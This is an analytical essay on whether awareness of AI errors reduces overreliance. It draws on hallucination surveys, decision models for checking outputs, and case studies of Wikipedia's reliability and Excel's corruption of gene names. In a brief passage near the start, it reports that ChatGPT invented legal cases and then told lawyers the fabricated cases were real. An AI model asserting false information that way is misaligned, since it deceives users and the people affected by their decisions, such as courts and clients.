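# Will public awareness of AI errors reduce overreliance on AI?

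## What the prediction says and what would count as evidence

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. It has drawn more attention since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write fluently whether or not the content is true. Researchers call a plausible output that is false or has no source a hallucination. Many people expect overreliance to shrink by itself because users will grow sceptical as news stories, warnings and personal experience teach the public that AI makes mistakes.

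The software developer Simon Willison expressed this expectation in May 2023, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, after a federal judge in New York confronted lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Willison observed that users ignore warnings and small print but respond well to stories, and he suspected that this story would spread far enough to "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By then, Damien Charlotin's database listed 116 court decisions on hallucinated material from 12 countries, including 20 decisions from that month.

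The list is suggestive but not conclusive. Some of the lawyers may never have heard the story, and others may have known it well and still believed the answer in front of them. Lawyers may also have been using chatbots so much more by 2025 that bad filings increased even as each lawyer became more careful. These explanations have different remedies, and telling them apart requires knowing which step failed between hearing about AI errors and rejecting one.

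### From knowing about errors to rejecting one

For awareness to prevent reliance on a wrong answer, the user must know that the tool makes mistakes, doubt this particular answer, check it against another source (verification), find the error (detection) and decline to act on the answer (rejection). Any of these steps can fail. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

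Of the steps the prediction depends on, public awareness is the closest to being met. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, and 82% of those who used LLMs already knew about hallucinations. Awareness is not universal, though. A lawyer in the 2023 case swore that he had not known ChatGPT's content could be false, and a few of Ryser's participants apparently learned about hallucinations from the questionnaire.

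Doubt about a particular answer is harder to create, because general facts about a tool are a poor guide to whether that answer is right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI whose reliability varies from task to task, assumes that users may have seen benchmark scores or heard anecdotes but cannot observe how reliable the tool is on the question they are asking. Such a user can believe that one answer in twenty is wrong and still have no reason to suspect the one they are reading. Among Ryser's participants, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Of those who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but an error that looks right would not prompt such a check.

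Verification takes time, and people often use chatbots to save time. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75% reported checking the output at least sometimes, but only 25% mentioned comparing it with other sources. Some of the others who checked read it over for relevance, grammar or tone. People who did not check said that the task was unimportant, that they had come to trust the tool, or that checking defeated the purpose of using it. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. In the survey of German speakers, 38% said they always verified, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Yet Ryser and colleagues found that some who said they always verified also admitted relying uncritically on summaries the chatbot had written, so self-reports probably overstate how much people check.

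People can also check an AI's answer and still miss the error. The New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, and it said they were. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' accounts, suggests that students catch obvious errors in familiar academic subjects but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar fields, where they need the help most.

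The last step, rejecting the answer, can also fail, because a user may see that an answer needs checking and rely on it anyway. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test (short puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong) and could consult an AI assistant. The experimenters varied the accuracy of the assistant's recommendations. Faulty advice lowered accuracy below that of people working without AI. Consulting the assistant raised participants' confidence even when it had led them to a wrong answer, but for the prediction to hold, confidence would have to fall in those cases. We can't tell from these results whether participants missed the errors or noticed something wrong and followed the advice anyway.

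Since each step depends on the one before, the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has. Users would then stop 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of wrong answers. A publicity campaign that made everyone aware of AI errors but changed nothing else would raise this to 41%. Where most people already know that AI makes mistakes, more news of errors can do little unless it also makes one of the later steps more likely to succeed.

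### Use, trust and reliance

Much confusion about the prediction comes from treating several different quantities as one. The table sets them side by side.

| Term | Meaning | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Knowing that a tool makes mistakes, from news, warnings, teaching or experience | Survey question |
| Trust | An attitude: how far a person expects the tool to be right | Questionnaire rating |
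| Use | How often people turn to the tool, whatever they then do with its output | Share of people using it, number of queries |
| Reliance | Behaviour: acting on the tool's output | Share of outputs accepted |
| Overreliance | Accepting output that is wrong | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
| Underreliance | Rejecting output that is right | Share of right outputs rejected |
| Calibration | The match between how far a person relies on a tool and how often it is right | Acceptance set against correctness, case by case |

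A poll that finds falling trust in AI is weak evidence of falling overreliance, because trust and reliance often move together but neither reliably measures the other. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, and that a high trust rating doesn't show whether the person relied on the right outputs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also treat overreliance as an action, not a feeling about the system, and note that people rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload as well.

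Underreliance also matters, because scepticism can do harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and may lose a patient the tool would have helped to save.

Agreement with an AI can also be a misleading sign of reliance, because someone who already held the same false belief will agree without having relied on the AI. Most experimenters deal with this by asking for a decision first, then showing the AI's advice and letting the participant revise. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. It isolates the influence of the advice but is somewhat less realistic, since people often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own.

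Growing use, then, does not show overreliance. If a person asks a chatbot 100 questions a month, 10% of its answers are wrong, and the person accepts half of the wrong ones, that person accepts five errors. If a year later the same person asks 300 questions a month, 4% of the answers are wrong, and the person accepts a quarter of those, the total is three errors. Use has tripled, but overreliance has halved from 50% to 25%. Some of the added use may also be for things that hardly matter; several of Kelley's respondents said they used generative AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks. The 116 court decisions don't show what share of errors lawyers accepted either, because they leave out every filing in which a lawyer used a chatbot and caught the false citation in time.

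### When a check pays

Leaving an answer unchecked can be perfectly sensible. A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if the user accepts a wrong answer, d is the chance that the check finds the error, and c is the money or time that checking takes.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, accepting a wrong one costs $200, and a check takes $5 worth of time and finds 80% of errors. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8, so it is worth doing. If only 2% of answers are wrong, it prevents an expected loss of $3.20, so the user is better off not checking. If the error rate is 2% but accepting a wrong answer costs $10,000, the check prevents an expected loss of $160, which is 32 times its cost.

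If an AI gets 2% of 100 answers wrong and each mistake costs $200, a user who never checks loses $400. A user who checks every answer spends $500 on checking and loses $80 to errors that slip past, for a total of $580. If each mistake costs $10,000, never checking costs $20,000 and always checking costs $4,500. The user who never checks accepts two wrong answers in both cases, so an experimenter who counted only accepted errors would score both cases the same. But not checking is a reasonable decision when a mistake costs $200, and the kind of overreliance that awareness ought to correct when a mistake costs $10,000.

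People seem to reason roughly this way. A quarter of the participants in the German-speaking survey said they check more when a mistake would have worse consequences. One added that they were more likely to verify an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge and the less logical it seemed.

News about AI errors directly affects only one of the four quantities in the rule, the user's estimate of p. With $200 at stake, the break-even point is an error rate of about 3.1%, so learning that the true rate is 5% should lead someone who had assumed 1% to start checking, but it gives someone who already assumed 5% no new reason to check. A person who hears only that AI can make mistakes has no number to compare with 3.1%. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents asked for information on how often AI is wrong and which categories of answer are more reliable. Publicity can also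 lower the user's estimate. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an AI agent's work on a multi-step task, warns that optimistic talk of benchmark scores can lead users to check less or stop altogether.

A more formal version of the rule comes from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model a worker hands a task to an AI system and chooses an amount of effort, s, to spend on verifying the result. The net gain from that effort is

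(1 − pₐ) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The first factor is the chance that the AI is wrong. The bracket is the value of finding an error. It multiplies the difference between success (a benefit b) and failure (a loss ℓ) by p_w, the chance that the worker gets the task right on redoing it, and then subtracts C_w, the cost of redoing it. φ(s) is the probability of detection and C_v(s) is the cost of verifying. The bracket replaces L in the simpler rule, which doesn't account for an error being less worth finding if the cost of redoing the task is high or if the worker might well get it wrong too.

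In this model, a worker with no bias and an accurate view of the AI's error rate can still rationally delegate and skip the check. Telling this worker that AI makes mistakes would change nothing, because the worker already knows. The worker's stake can also differ from the institution's. In the paper's worked example, the gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so a level of checking that suits the worker can be too low for the institution.

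As AI improves and makes fewer errors, p falls, and skipping the check becomes reasonable for more tasks. Better AI may also lower d. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable systems make errors harder to detect because their outputs are more convincing. At some point checking is worth the effort only when L is large, and a user who formed habits on low-stakes questions may not notice when the stakes are high.

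### Discrimination and general caution

If awareness does change what people accept, they may have become better at telling wrong answers from right ones (discrimination), or they may be accepting less of everything (general caution). A researcher who counts only accepted errors may not be able to tell the two apart.

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI answers, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A user accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. After reading about AI failures, the user accepts 75% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones.

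| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 90 | 81 | 67.5 | −13.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 3.6 | −2.4 |

Overreliance has dropped from 60% to 36%, which seems to support the prediction, but the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They have given up 13.5 right answers to avoid 2.4 wrong ones.

Signal detection theory makes the last point exact. It is a standard method for separating discrimination from response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject. Its measure of discrimination, d′ (unrelated to the d of the checking rule), is z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted), where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. Before the change, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, and afterwards it is 0.67 − (−0.36) = 1.03. Response bias, which is minus the average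 of the two z values, goes from −0.77, a strong lean towards accepting, to −0.16, a slight one.

The user lost about 5.6 right answers for each error avoided, so the new caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 5.6 times as much harm as losing a right one. That may well be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a dinner recipe. If the user's discrimination had improved to a d′ of about 1.64, they could have avoided the same 2.4 errors while still accepting 90% of the right answers.

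Experiments with AI advice suggest that people discriminate poorly between correct and incorrect advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from 10 datasets, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. These participants were already cautious and mostly stuck to their first view, right or wrong. Because the AI was correct in 77% of all cases, making them warier would probably have lowered their accuracy. These results may not carry over to chatbots, where the user often has no first view to stick to.

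Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the same distinction in terms of lost performance. They compare real participants with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants do, but picks the best occasions for it. They call the participants' shortfall against this benchmark discrimination loss. The remaining loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, is reliance loss. Reanalysing an earlier experiment with questions from a law-school admission test, they found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A warning that persuaded those participants to follow the AI less often, without telling them where it was weak, would have left most of the loss in place.

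Overall accuracy is also an unreliable measure of overreliance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares ways of presenting AI support and finds similar accuracy across them, but designs built around a recommendation led people to demand less evidence before deciding.

### Results that would confirm or refute the prediction

A proper test must establish that awareness rose, use outputs whose correctness the researchers know, and record separately how often people accept right and wrong outputs. It must also use tasks where checking is worth the effort, because otherwise people who keep accepting errors may just be using their time sensibly.

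The prediction would be fully confirmed if people who had learned about a tool's errors accepted a clearly smaller share of its wrong outputs than comparable people who had not, and about the same share of its right ones. In the example of 100 answers, acceptance of wrong answers would fall from 60% to 36% while acceptance of right answers stayed near 90%. If acceptance of right answers also fell, to 75%, the prediction would still be literally correct because overreliance went down, but underreliance would have increased and users would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

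The prediction would be refuted if people demonstrably know that the tool makes errors, and checking takes little effort compared with the loss it could prevent, but they still accept the same share of wrong outputs as before. They might well say they trust the tool less while continuing to accept its errors.

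## Wikipedia after its errors became public

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit, is an early test of the prediction. News of its errors spread widely in 2005, teachers warned students about them for years afterwards, and researchers studied what the students did. Readers were warned that any article might be wrong, but they weren't told which ones were.

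### The Seigenthaler hoax and the warnings that followed

On May 26, 2005, an anonymous editor created an article about John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had worked for Attorney General Robert Kennedy. The editor falsely wrote that Seigenthaler had briefly been a suspect in the assassinations of Kennedy and his brother, President John F. Kennedy. Three days later a volunteer corrected one misspelled word but left the accusation in place. It stayed online for four months, until a friend alerted Seigenthaler and a colleague replaced the text.

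In *USA Today* on November 29, Seigenthaler called Wikipedia a "flawed and irresponsible research tool". CNN and National Public Radio interviewed him alongside Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales. The business editor of the *New York Times* told his staff not to use Wikipedia to check anything for the paper. In December a manager at a delivery company in Nashville admitted that he had written the Wikipedia article as a joke for a colleague, unaware that people used the site as a serious reference.

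Schools warned students about Wikipedia. Mothe and Sahut, in *How trust in Wikipedia evolves*, cite research from Sweden, Britain, the United States and France on teachers who discouraged or even prohibited its use, often while using it heavily themselves. In 2012 they surveyed 841 French school pupils and university students aged 11 to 25 and found that 67.9% had heard or read criticism of Wikipedia, and 53.8% had heard it from a teacher.

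### Use and doubt side by side

The publicity did not drive readers away. Just over a year after the scandal, Pew Research Center (2007) found that 36% of American adults who were online used Wikipedia, including 46% of adult students. Half of graduates consulted it, compared with 22% of people whose education had ended at high school. In spring 2009, 82% of students surveyed at six US campuses used it for coursework. Selwyn and Gorard (2016), in *Students' use of Wikipedia as an academic resource*, put the figure at 87.5% among 1,658 students at two Australian universities. These surveys asked different people different questions, so they do not give a growth rate, but none gives any sign of a decline. Readership has been falling more recently, according to *Reader Foundational Research Oct 2025* (2025), but a decline some twenty years after the hoax is unlikely to be a reaction to it.

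Students kept using Wikipedia despite their doubts about it. Lim (2009), in *How and Why Do College Students Use Wikipedia?*, surveyed 134 students in an introductory course at a large public university in the American Midwest, all of whom had used it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their past experience with Wikipedia at 5.52 on average and the quality of its information at 4.59. Lim explains that they knew they ought to be sceptical, so they marked the quality down despite their good experiences. As reasons for using Wikipedia, they rated ease (6.14) and speed (5.93) well above accurate information (3.65) and trust (3.62).

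Lim then tested seven possible influences on how often students had used Wikipedia in the previous semester. Only usefulness, a score that combined ease, speed, immediate need and useful content, still predicted use once the other six were in the model. This gives only limited support to the idea that people keep using a convenient tool whatever they think of its reliability, because students' expectations of Wikipedia, including whether they would find accurate information there, also predicted use when Lim tested them alone. Those expectations correlated at 0.60 with usefulness, and the sample was too small to separate the two well.

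In a later study, 175 students in Florida, from fourth grade to graduate school, chose sources for a project on Burmese pythons from a simulated page of search results. *The Wikipedia research conundrum*, from the library organisation OCLC, reports that 99 of them mentioned that anyone can edit Wikipedia, and 70 thought this was a drawback. More than half of those who mentioned it still picked Wikipedia as helpful, compared with 54% of those who didn't, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Some of the students who didn't mention open editing may also have known about it, which would blur the comparison. Still, if thinking about open editing strongly discouraged students from using Wikipedia, some sign of that should have appeared in these results.

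### How far the readers were right

Wikipedia was more reliable than the scandal implied, so people who kept using it were not simply ignoring good advice. In December 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, along with 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. Wikipedia had about a third more errors overall. Britannica called the study "fatally flawed", partly because reviewers had seen only extracts of some of its articles, but *Nature* stood by the results. Accuracy in science articles is also weak evidence of accuracy in biographies of minor public figures, where the Seigenthaler hoax had gone unnoticed. In 2007 the German computing magazine *c't* compared four digital encyclopedias and found no more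 errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals.

In response to the scandal, Wikipedia stopped unregistered users from creating new articles in English and introduced stricter sourcing rules for biographies of living people. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) found that references became steadily more common over the following decade or so. References give editors something to check, though they don't guarantee that a statement is true. Editors also catch most known hoaxes quickly. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) cites an analysis by Kumar and colleagues in which 92% of known hoaxes lasted less than a day and about 1% survived for more than a year. Those figures exclude hoaxes that nobody has found.

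Publicity about errors therefore did some good, but much of that good came through the people who ran and edited Wikipedia. A reader who accepted 70% of the false statements they read in both 2005 and 2015 would have believed fewer falsehoods in 2015 if the articles contained fewer. That reader would have been just as overreliant, although skipping a check would have become more reasonable.

### A place to start

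Many students used Wikipedia in a way that allowed for its faults. Head and Eisenberg (2010), in *How today's college students use Wikipedia for course-related research*, concluded that students combined it with other sources. They surveyed 2,318 students and held focus groups with 86, according to Miller (2010) in *Students Use Wikipedia Early and Often*. The University of Washington's *UW study finds Wikipedia first stop for many student researchers* (2010) reported that 52% used Wikipedia frequently for background information, even if an instructor had advised against it. Head said they did so "knowing its limitations".

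The timing of that use supports her. According to Campus Technology's *8 in 10 Students Turn to Wikipedia for Research* (2010), 40% turned to Wikipedia at the very beginning of a project and 30% near the beginning, but only 2% towards the end. Nearly all the students also used course readings (97%) and research databases (93%). The Australian students Selwyn and Gorard studied also described Wikipedia mostly as an introduction or a supplement. A student who gets an overview there and then reads proper sources may discover that the overview was wrong. If awareness of errors caused this habit, it partly succeeded, though an experimenter who counted only visits to Wikipedia would miss that.

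Awareness may not be the main cause, though. People have long used encyclopedias as a starting point, and teachers' rules gave students a separate reason not to be seen ending their research with one. Most of Head and Eisenberg's respondents neither cited Wikipedia nor told their professors that they used it. Among the older students in Mothe and Sahut's survey, 50.3% refused to cite it, 18% always cited it, and 31.7% said it depended on the teacher. An article's accuracy does not depend on the teacher, so at least that last group was responding to the teacher rather than to the risk of error. A student who takes a date from Wikipedia without citing it has still relied on it, and the teacher is less likely to notice that the date might need checking.

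The French survey also found that trust varied with the task and with schooling. Pupils aged 11 to 15 trusted Wikipedia more for schoolwork than for leisure. Pupils aged 16 to 18 trusted it less for schoolwork than the younger pupils did, and master's students trusted it least for academic work but more for leisure. University students nevertheless used Wikipedia more often than school pupils did. Being more cautious when a grade is at stake is sensible, but the caution may equally reflect what students think teachers will accept. Only 31.7% of the youngest group believed their teachers had a poor opinion of Wikipedia, compared with 76.7% of master's students. The survey compared age groups at a single moment, and only about 15% of the university students invited took part, so it can't show that individual students grew more sceptical as they got older.

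Mothe and Sahut conclude that the respondents' distrust came largely from what other people said. It did not come from finding errors. In the same survey, 92.7% described the information they had found on Wikipedia as accurate, and in answers to open questions only one of the 841 mentioned having found mistakes. However, good experience is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because someone who doesn't notice a false statement will remember the article as accurate. That experience can gradually lead them to discount a correct warning.

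### Checking and finding errors

Readers' weakest point was checking what they read. Menchen-Trevino and Hargittai (2011), in *Young adults' credibility assessment of Wikipedia*, observed 210 students at two Midwestern universities searching for information online, and 77% used Wikipedia at least once. Many said they knew they should check what they found there, but fewer than 25% of those who used it did so by following a reference or searching elsewhere, according to Hack Education's *Research Examines How Students Assess Credibility of Wikipedia* (2011). Bruns (2009), in *Perceptions of Wikipedia's Credibility*, reported 27% from an earlier conference talk on the study. Hargittai told The Chronicle of Higher Education, in *Wikipedia's Editing Process Is Still a Mystery to Students*, that none of them opened an article's history or discussion page, which show editors' changes and disputes.

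These tasks were hypothetical, with little at stake, so some students may have been right not to verify. Lim and Simon (2011), in *Credibility judgment and verification behavior of college students concerning Wikipedia*, found that students who did not verify were more willing to settle for information that was good enough. Ordinary readers check even less, at least by following citations. Only 0.3% of page visitors click on one, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged these clicks on the English edition for a month and found more of them on shorter and lower-quality pages. Piccardi's explanation is that people go to the references when the article lacks the information they came for, so the pattern may not mean that readers check more where errors are most likely.

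Even careful reading often fails to expose an error. Lucassen (2013), in *Trust in Online Information*, came closest to measuring overreliance directly. He showed 657 members of Dutch-language web forums one of three Wikipedia articles on car engines. Some saw the original, and others saw a version with errors planted in a quarter or half of the concepts. The worst version also had a wrong opening definition. Participants then said whether they trusted the information. Lucassen counted participants as experts if they worked in the car industry or had cars as a hobby.

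| | Trusted the original | Trusted the worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Novices | 69.8% | 72.7% |

Those results correspond to a d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination, of about 0.5 for the experts and roughly zero for the novices. The novices were more suspicious of the accurate article than the experts were, but this didn't help them, because they were just as willing to trust the false one. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to judge the article's credibility. They also gave only one verdict on a text that was still half correct, so we can't infer from the figures how many individual false statements they believed.

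When Lucassen asked for reasons, a third of the novices who gave one pointed to the source. People cited Wikipedia as a reason both to trust the article and to distrust it. The University of Twente's *Blind faith in Wikipedia* describes a group who distrusted everything on the site as a matter of principle. That attitude doesn't seem to improve judgment. According to *The Wikipedia paradox* (2013), a summary of Lucassen's doctoral research, people with a negative view of Wikipedia were worse at judging whether an individual article was trustworthy. Blanket distrust may lead people to stop looking closely, or people who cannot judge articles may fall back on it.

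The cues readers use can mislead them. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) describes an experiment with real Wikipedia hoaxes in which people often mistook long, well-referenced hoaxes for genuine articles, and short, unreferenced but true articles for hoaxes. Experienced volunteers who screen new articles made similar mistakes. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) reports that people correctly told hoaxes from real articles 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A student who has learned to look for references but not to open them may be easier to fool with a well-referenced hoax.

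Lucassen tested his readers once, several years after the Seigenthaler story, and 73% of novices trusted the worst version. Nobody had run the same experiment before the story, so it is unclear whether the years of warnings had lowered that figure substantially, for example from 90% in 2004, or not at all.

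## Excel and the corrupted gene names

Researchers have used the same method to count how often a spreadsheet error appeared in genetics papers before and after it was widely publicised. A comparison like this is missing for Wikipedia.

Geneticists refer to each gene by a short symbol, and some symbols, such as SEPT2 and MARCH1, look like dates. When someone types or pastes them into Microsoft Excel, or opens a text file that contains them, the program by default changes them to 2-Sep and 1-Mar without telling the user. Excel stores each date only as a number that counts the days since the start of 1900, so changing the cell's format to text doesn't restore the symbol. A SEPT2 entered in 2016 would become 42615.

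### Twelve years of warnings

Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004), in *Mistaken Identifiers*, first described the problem, after software they were testing kept rejecting gene names as unknown. They found the same kind of error in LocusLink, a carefully maintained public database. They listed 30 gene names that Excel turned into dates, explained how to protect them and provided a program for detecting the damage, which made their warning far more specific than anything Wikipedia's readers received. But they also cautioned that every workaround required continued attention and that "even the most vigilant investigator" could slip. They hoped the conversions would stop being the default.

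Science bloggers have written about the problem since at least 2011, when *beware of gene names in excel* appeared. *Gene names, data corruption and Excel* (2021), on the blog What You're Doing Is Rather Desperate, lists other posts from 2012, 2016 and 2019–20.

In August 2016, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta published the most prominent warning, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*. They searched the Excel files attached to papers that 18 journals had published between 2005 and 2015. They found gene lists in 3,597 papers and confirmed errors in 704 of them, or 19.6%. Even in *BMC Bioinformatics*, which had published the 2004 warning, 13.8% of papers with gene lists contained errors. Some errors were in the first few rows of a file, which suggested to the researchers that nobody had reviewed it properly. They said they aimed to raise awareness, and concluded that the errors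 should be easy to avoid if researchers, reviewers and editors "remain vigilant".

Within a week, Genetic Literacy Project's *Years of genomic research botched with errors thanks to Excel quirk* (2016) excerpted a press report in which Ziemann called the error rate "quite striking and a little bit embarrassing". On the same day, a notice on the University of Würzburg's website reported the findings of Ziemann and colleagues.

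### The error rate before and after 2016

Five years later, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the publicity had worked. The team, which included Ziemann, expected errors to decline because researchers and publishers would now be aware of them. "We thought that the broader genomics community would know about it by now," Ziemann wrote in GenomeSpot's *Gene name errors* (2021).

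The team collected 166,139 genomics articles published from 2014 to 2020 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Of these, 11,117 had at least one gene list in an Excel file. A program flagged 3,470 of those as suspect, and four people spent a few weeks opening the files to check. They ruled out 34, which left 3,436 papers with confirmed errors, or 30.9% of those with Excel gene lists.

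| Year | Papers with Excel gene lists | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 936 | 282 | 30.1% |
| 2015 | 1,491 | 490 | 32.9% |
| 2016 | 1,579 | 471 | 29.8% |
| 2017 | 1,412 | 440 | 31.2% |
| 2018 | 1,653 | 464 | 28.1% |
| 2019 | 1,823 | 591 | 32.4% |
| 2020 | 2,223 | 698 | 31.4% |

The error rate was 31.0% for papers from 2014 to 2016 and 30.8% for those from 2017 to 2020. With samples this large, a true fall of more than about two percentage points is unlikely. Researchers may have prepared many of the 2017 papers before the warning came out, but that can't explain a rate of 31.4% in 2020. The number of papers with errors more than doubled over the seven years because the number with Excel gene lists also more than doubled.

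In The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research, raising concerns over scientific rigour*, the researchers compared the new figure of about 31% with the 20% from 2016 and said the problem was getting worse. The comparison doesn't support that, because the two scans measured different things. The second scan used gene lists from 741 journals, up from 18 in the first. Its program also recognised the five-digit numbers that converted dates leave behind, which the first had missed. These made up 15.7% of the affected files in a subset the team classified. Leaving them out would lower the rate from 30.9% to roughly 26%, so the different journals probably account for much of the remaining gap. The new method also gives a rate of over 30% for 2014 and 2015, which the first scan also covered. The increase mainly reflects the change in measurement, and the flat yearly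 series is better evidence on behaviour.

If gene lists grew longer, each would be more likely to include a vulnerable symbol, so even a constant error rate could mean that authors had become a little more careful. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspected that longer and more numerous lists explained the high rates in prestigious journals (44.1% in *Nature* and 52.7% in *Cell*), but they did not test this or ask authors whether they had heard of the problem. Their results are strong evidence that publicity failed to lower the error rate across the field, but they don't show how often people who knew about the error still made it.

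### Why the warnings changed so little

Many of those who made the error had probably never read a warning. Members of the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which names human genes, wrote in *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) that people working with tens of thousands of genes often "had no idea the auto-correction was occurring". Most researchers have no training in using spreadsheets effectively, according to *Eleven quick tips for properly handling tabular data*. New researchers also enter the field every year, so a burst of publicity in 2016 would have missed many of the people who prepared files in 2020.

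Those who knew about the problem had to remember it at the right moment, with nothing on the screen to remind them. If Excel converts 30 symbols in a list of 20,000 genes, it damages 0.15% of the rows, and someone scrolling through the file could easily miss them all. Checking takes little effort, because sorting the column brings the dates and numbers to the top. But an author who has never heard of the conversion assumes there is no chance of an error, so even a quick check seems pointless.

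Authors also had little to lose. Abeysooriya and colleagues acknowledged that some geneticists argue these errors rarely matter to a paper's conclusions. The errors mostly harm people who reuse the data. *Gene Updater* explains that software that looks for groups of genes working together doesn't recognise dates, so the converted genes drop out of the analysis. Ziemann and colleagues found 987 damaged files, and 166 of them contained no other information that would let a later user recover the original names. An author who knew about the problem might therefore reasonably skip a check that would be worth making for the field as a whole.

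Scientists also have to repeat their precautions. A careful scientist can protect the gene symbols and then save the list as a plain text file, which doesn't keep the protection. The Verge explained in 2020 that if a colleague opens that file in the usual way, Excel converts the symbols again. Suppose people open a file five times on its way to publication and take the right precaution nine times out of ten. The symbols would stay intact 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time.

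Error rates were somewhat lower in journals whose authors were most likely to know about the problem. The rate in the 2021 scan was 24.7% in both *BMC Bioinformatics* and *PLOS Computational Biology*. Awareness may have helped, but computational biologists are also more likely to analyse data by writing code, which doesn't convert gene names, and that alone could explain the difference.

### Warning spreadsheet users directly

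An experiment with students gives a better idea of what a warning does when people definitely receive it. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, studied mistakes that people make themselves when building a spreadsheet, not ones the program introduces. He first had 35 students each build a simple income forecast. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one.

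In a second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets. Panko told about half of them that 80% of earlier students had got one task wrong and 40% had got the other wrong. The warned students put their own chance of making an error at 56% on average, compared with 37% in the other group. Seven of the warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two (7%) of the others. The evidence is thin because these numbers are so small. If the warning had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time.

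The result suggests that awareness can reduce errors when each person receives a specific figure just before starting work. Yet three-quarters of the warned students still got at least one spreadsheet wrong. Some of their caution also seems to have worn off. Across both groups, students' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before the work to 38% afterwards. Panko had predicted this, reasoning that people who find and fix a few mistakes become more confident that none are left.

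Such confidence is risky because low error rates add up. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, put the usual rate at 1% to 5% of cells. Even at 1%, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People also notice very few of their own errors, according to the research review *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016).

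Thorne and Collins examined 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026 and found the same ordinary slips throughout. They wrote that many organisations had relied for decades on telling people to be careful, and "it has not worked". Their collection leaves out errors that were caught in time, so it can't show whether the warnings made failures less frequent. It does show that specific official warnings don't prevent every failure. In November 2023 the UK's data protection regulator told public authorities to stop releasing original spreadsheets in response to information requests, because the files can contain hidden personal data. South Gloucestershire Council later published a spreadsheet of comments on a planning application, and hidden sheets in the file exposed the details of 625 people.

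### Changes that did not rely on vigilance

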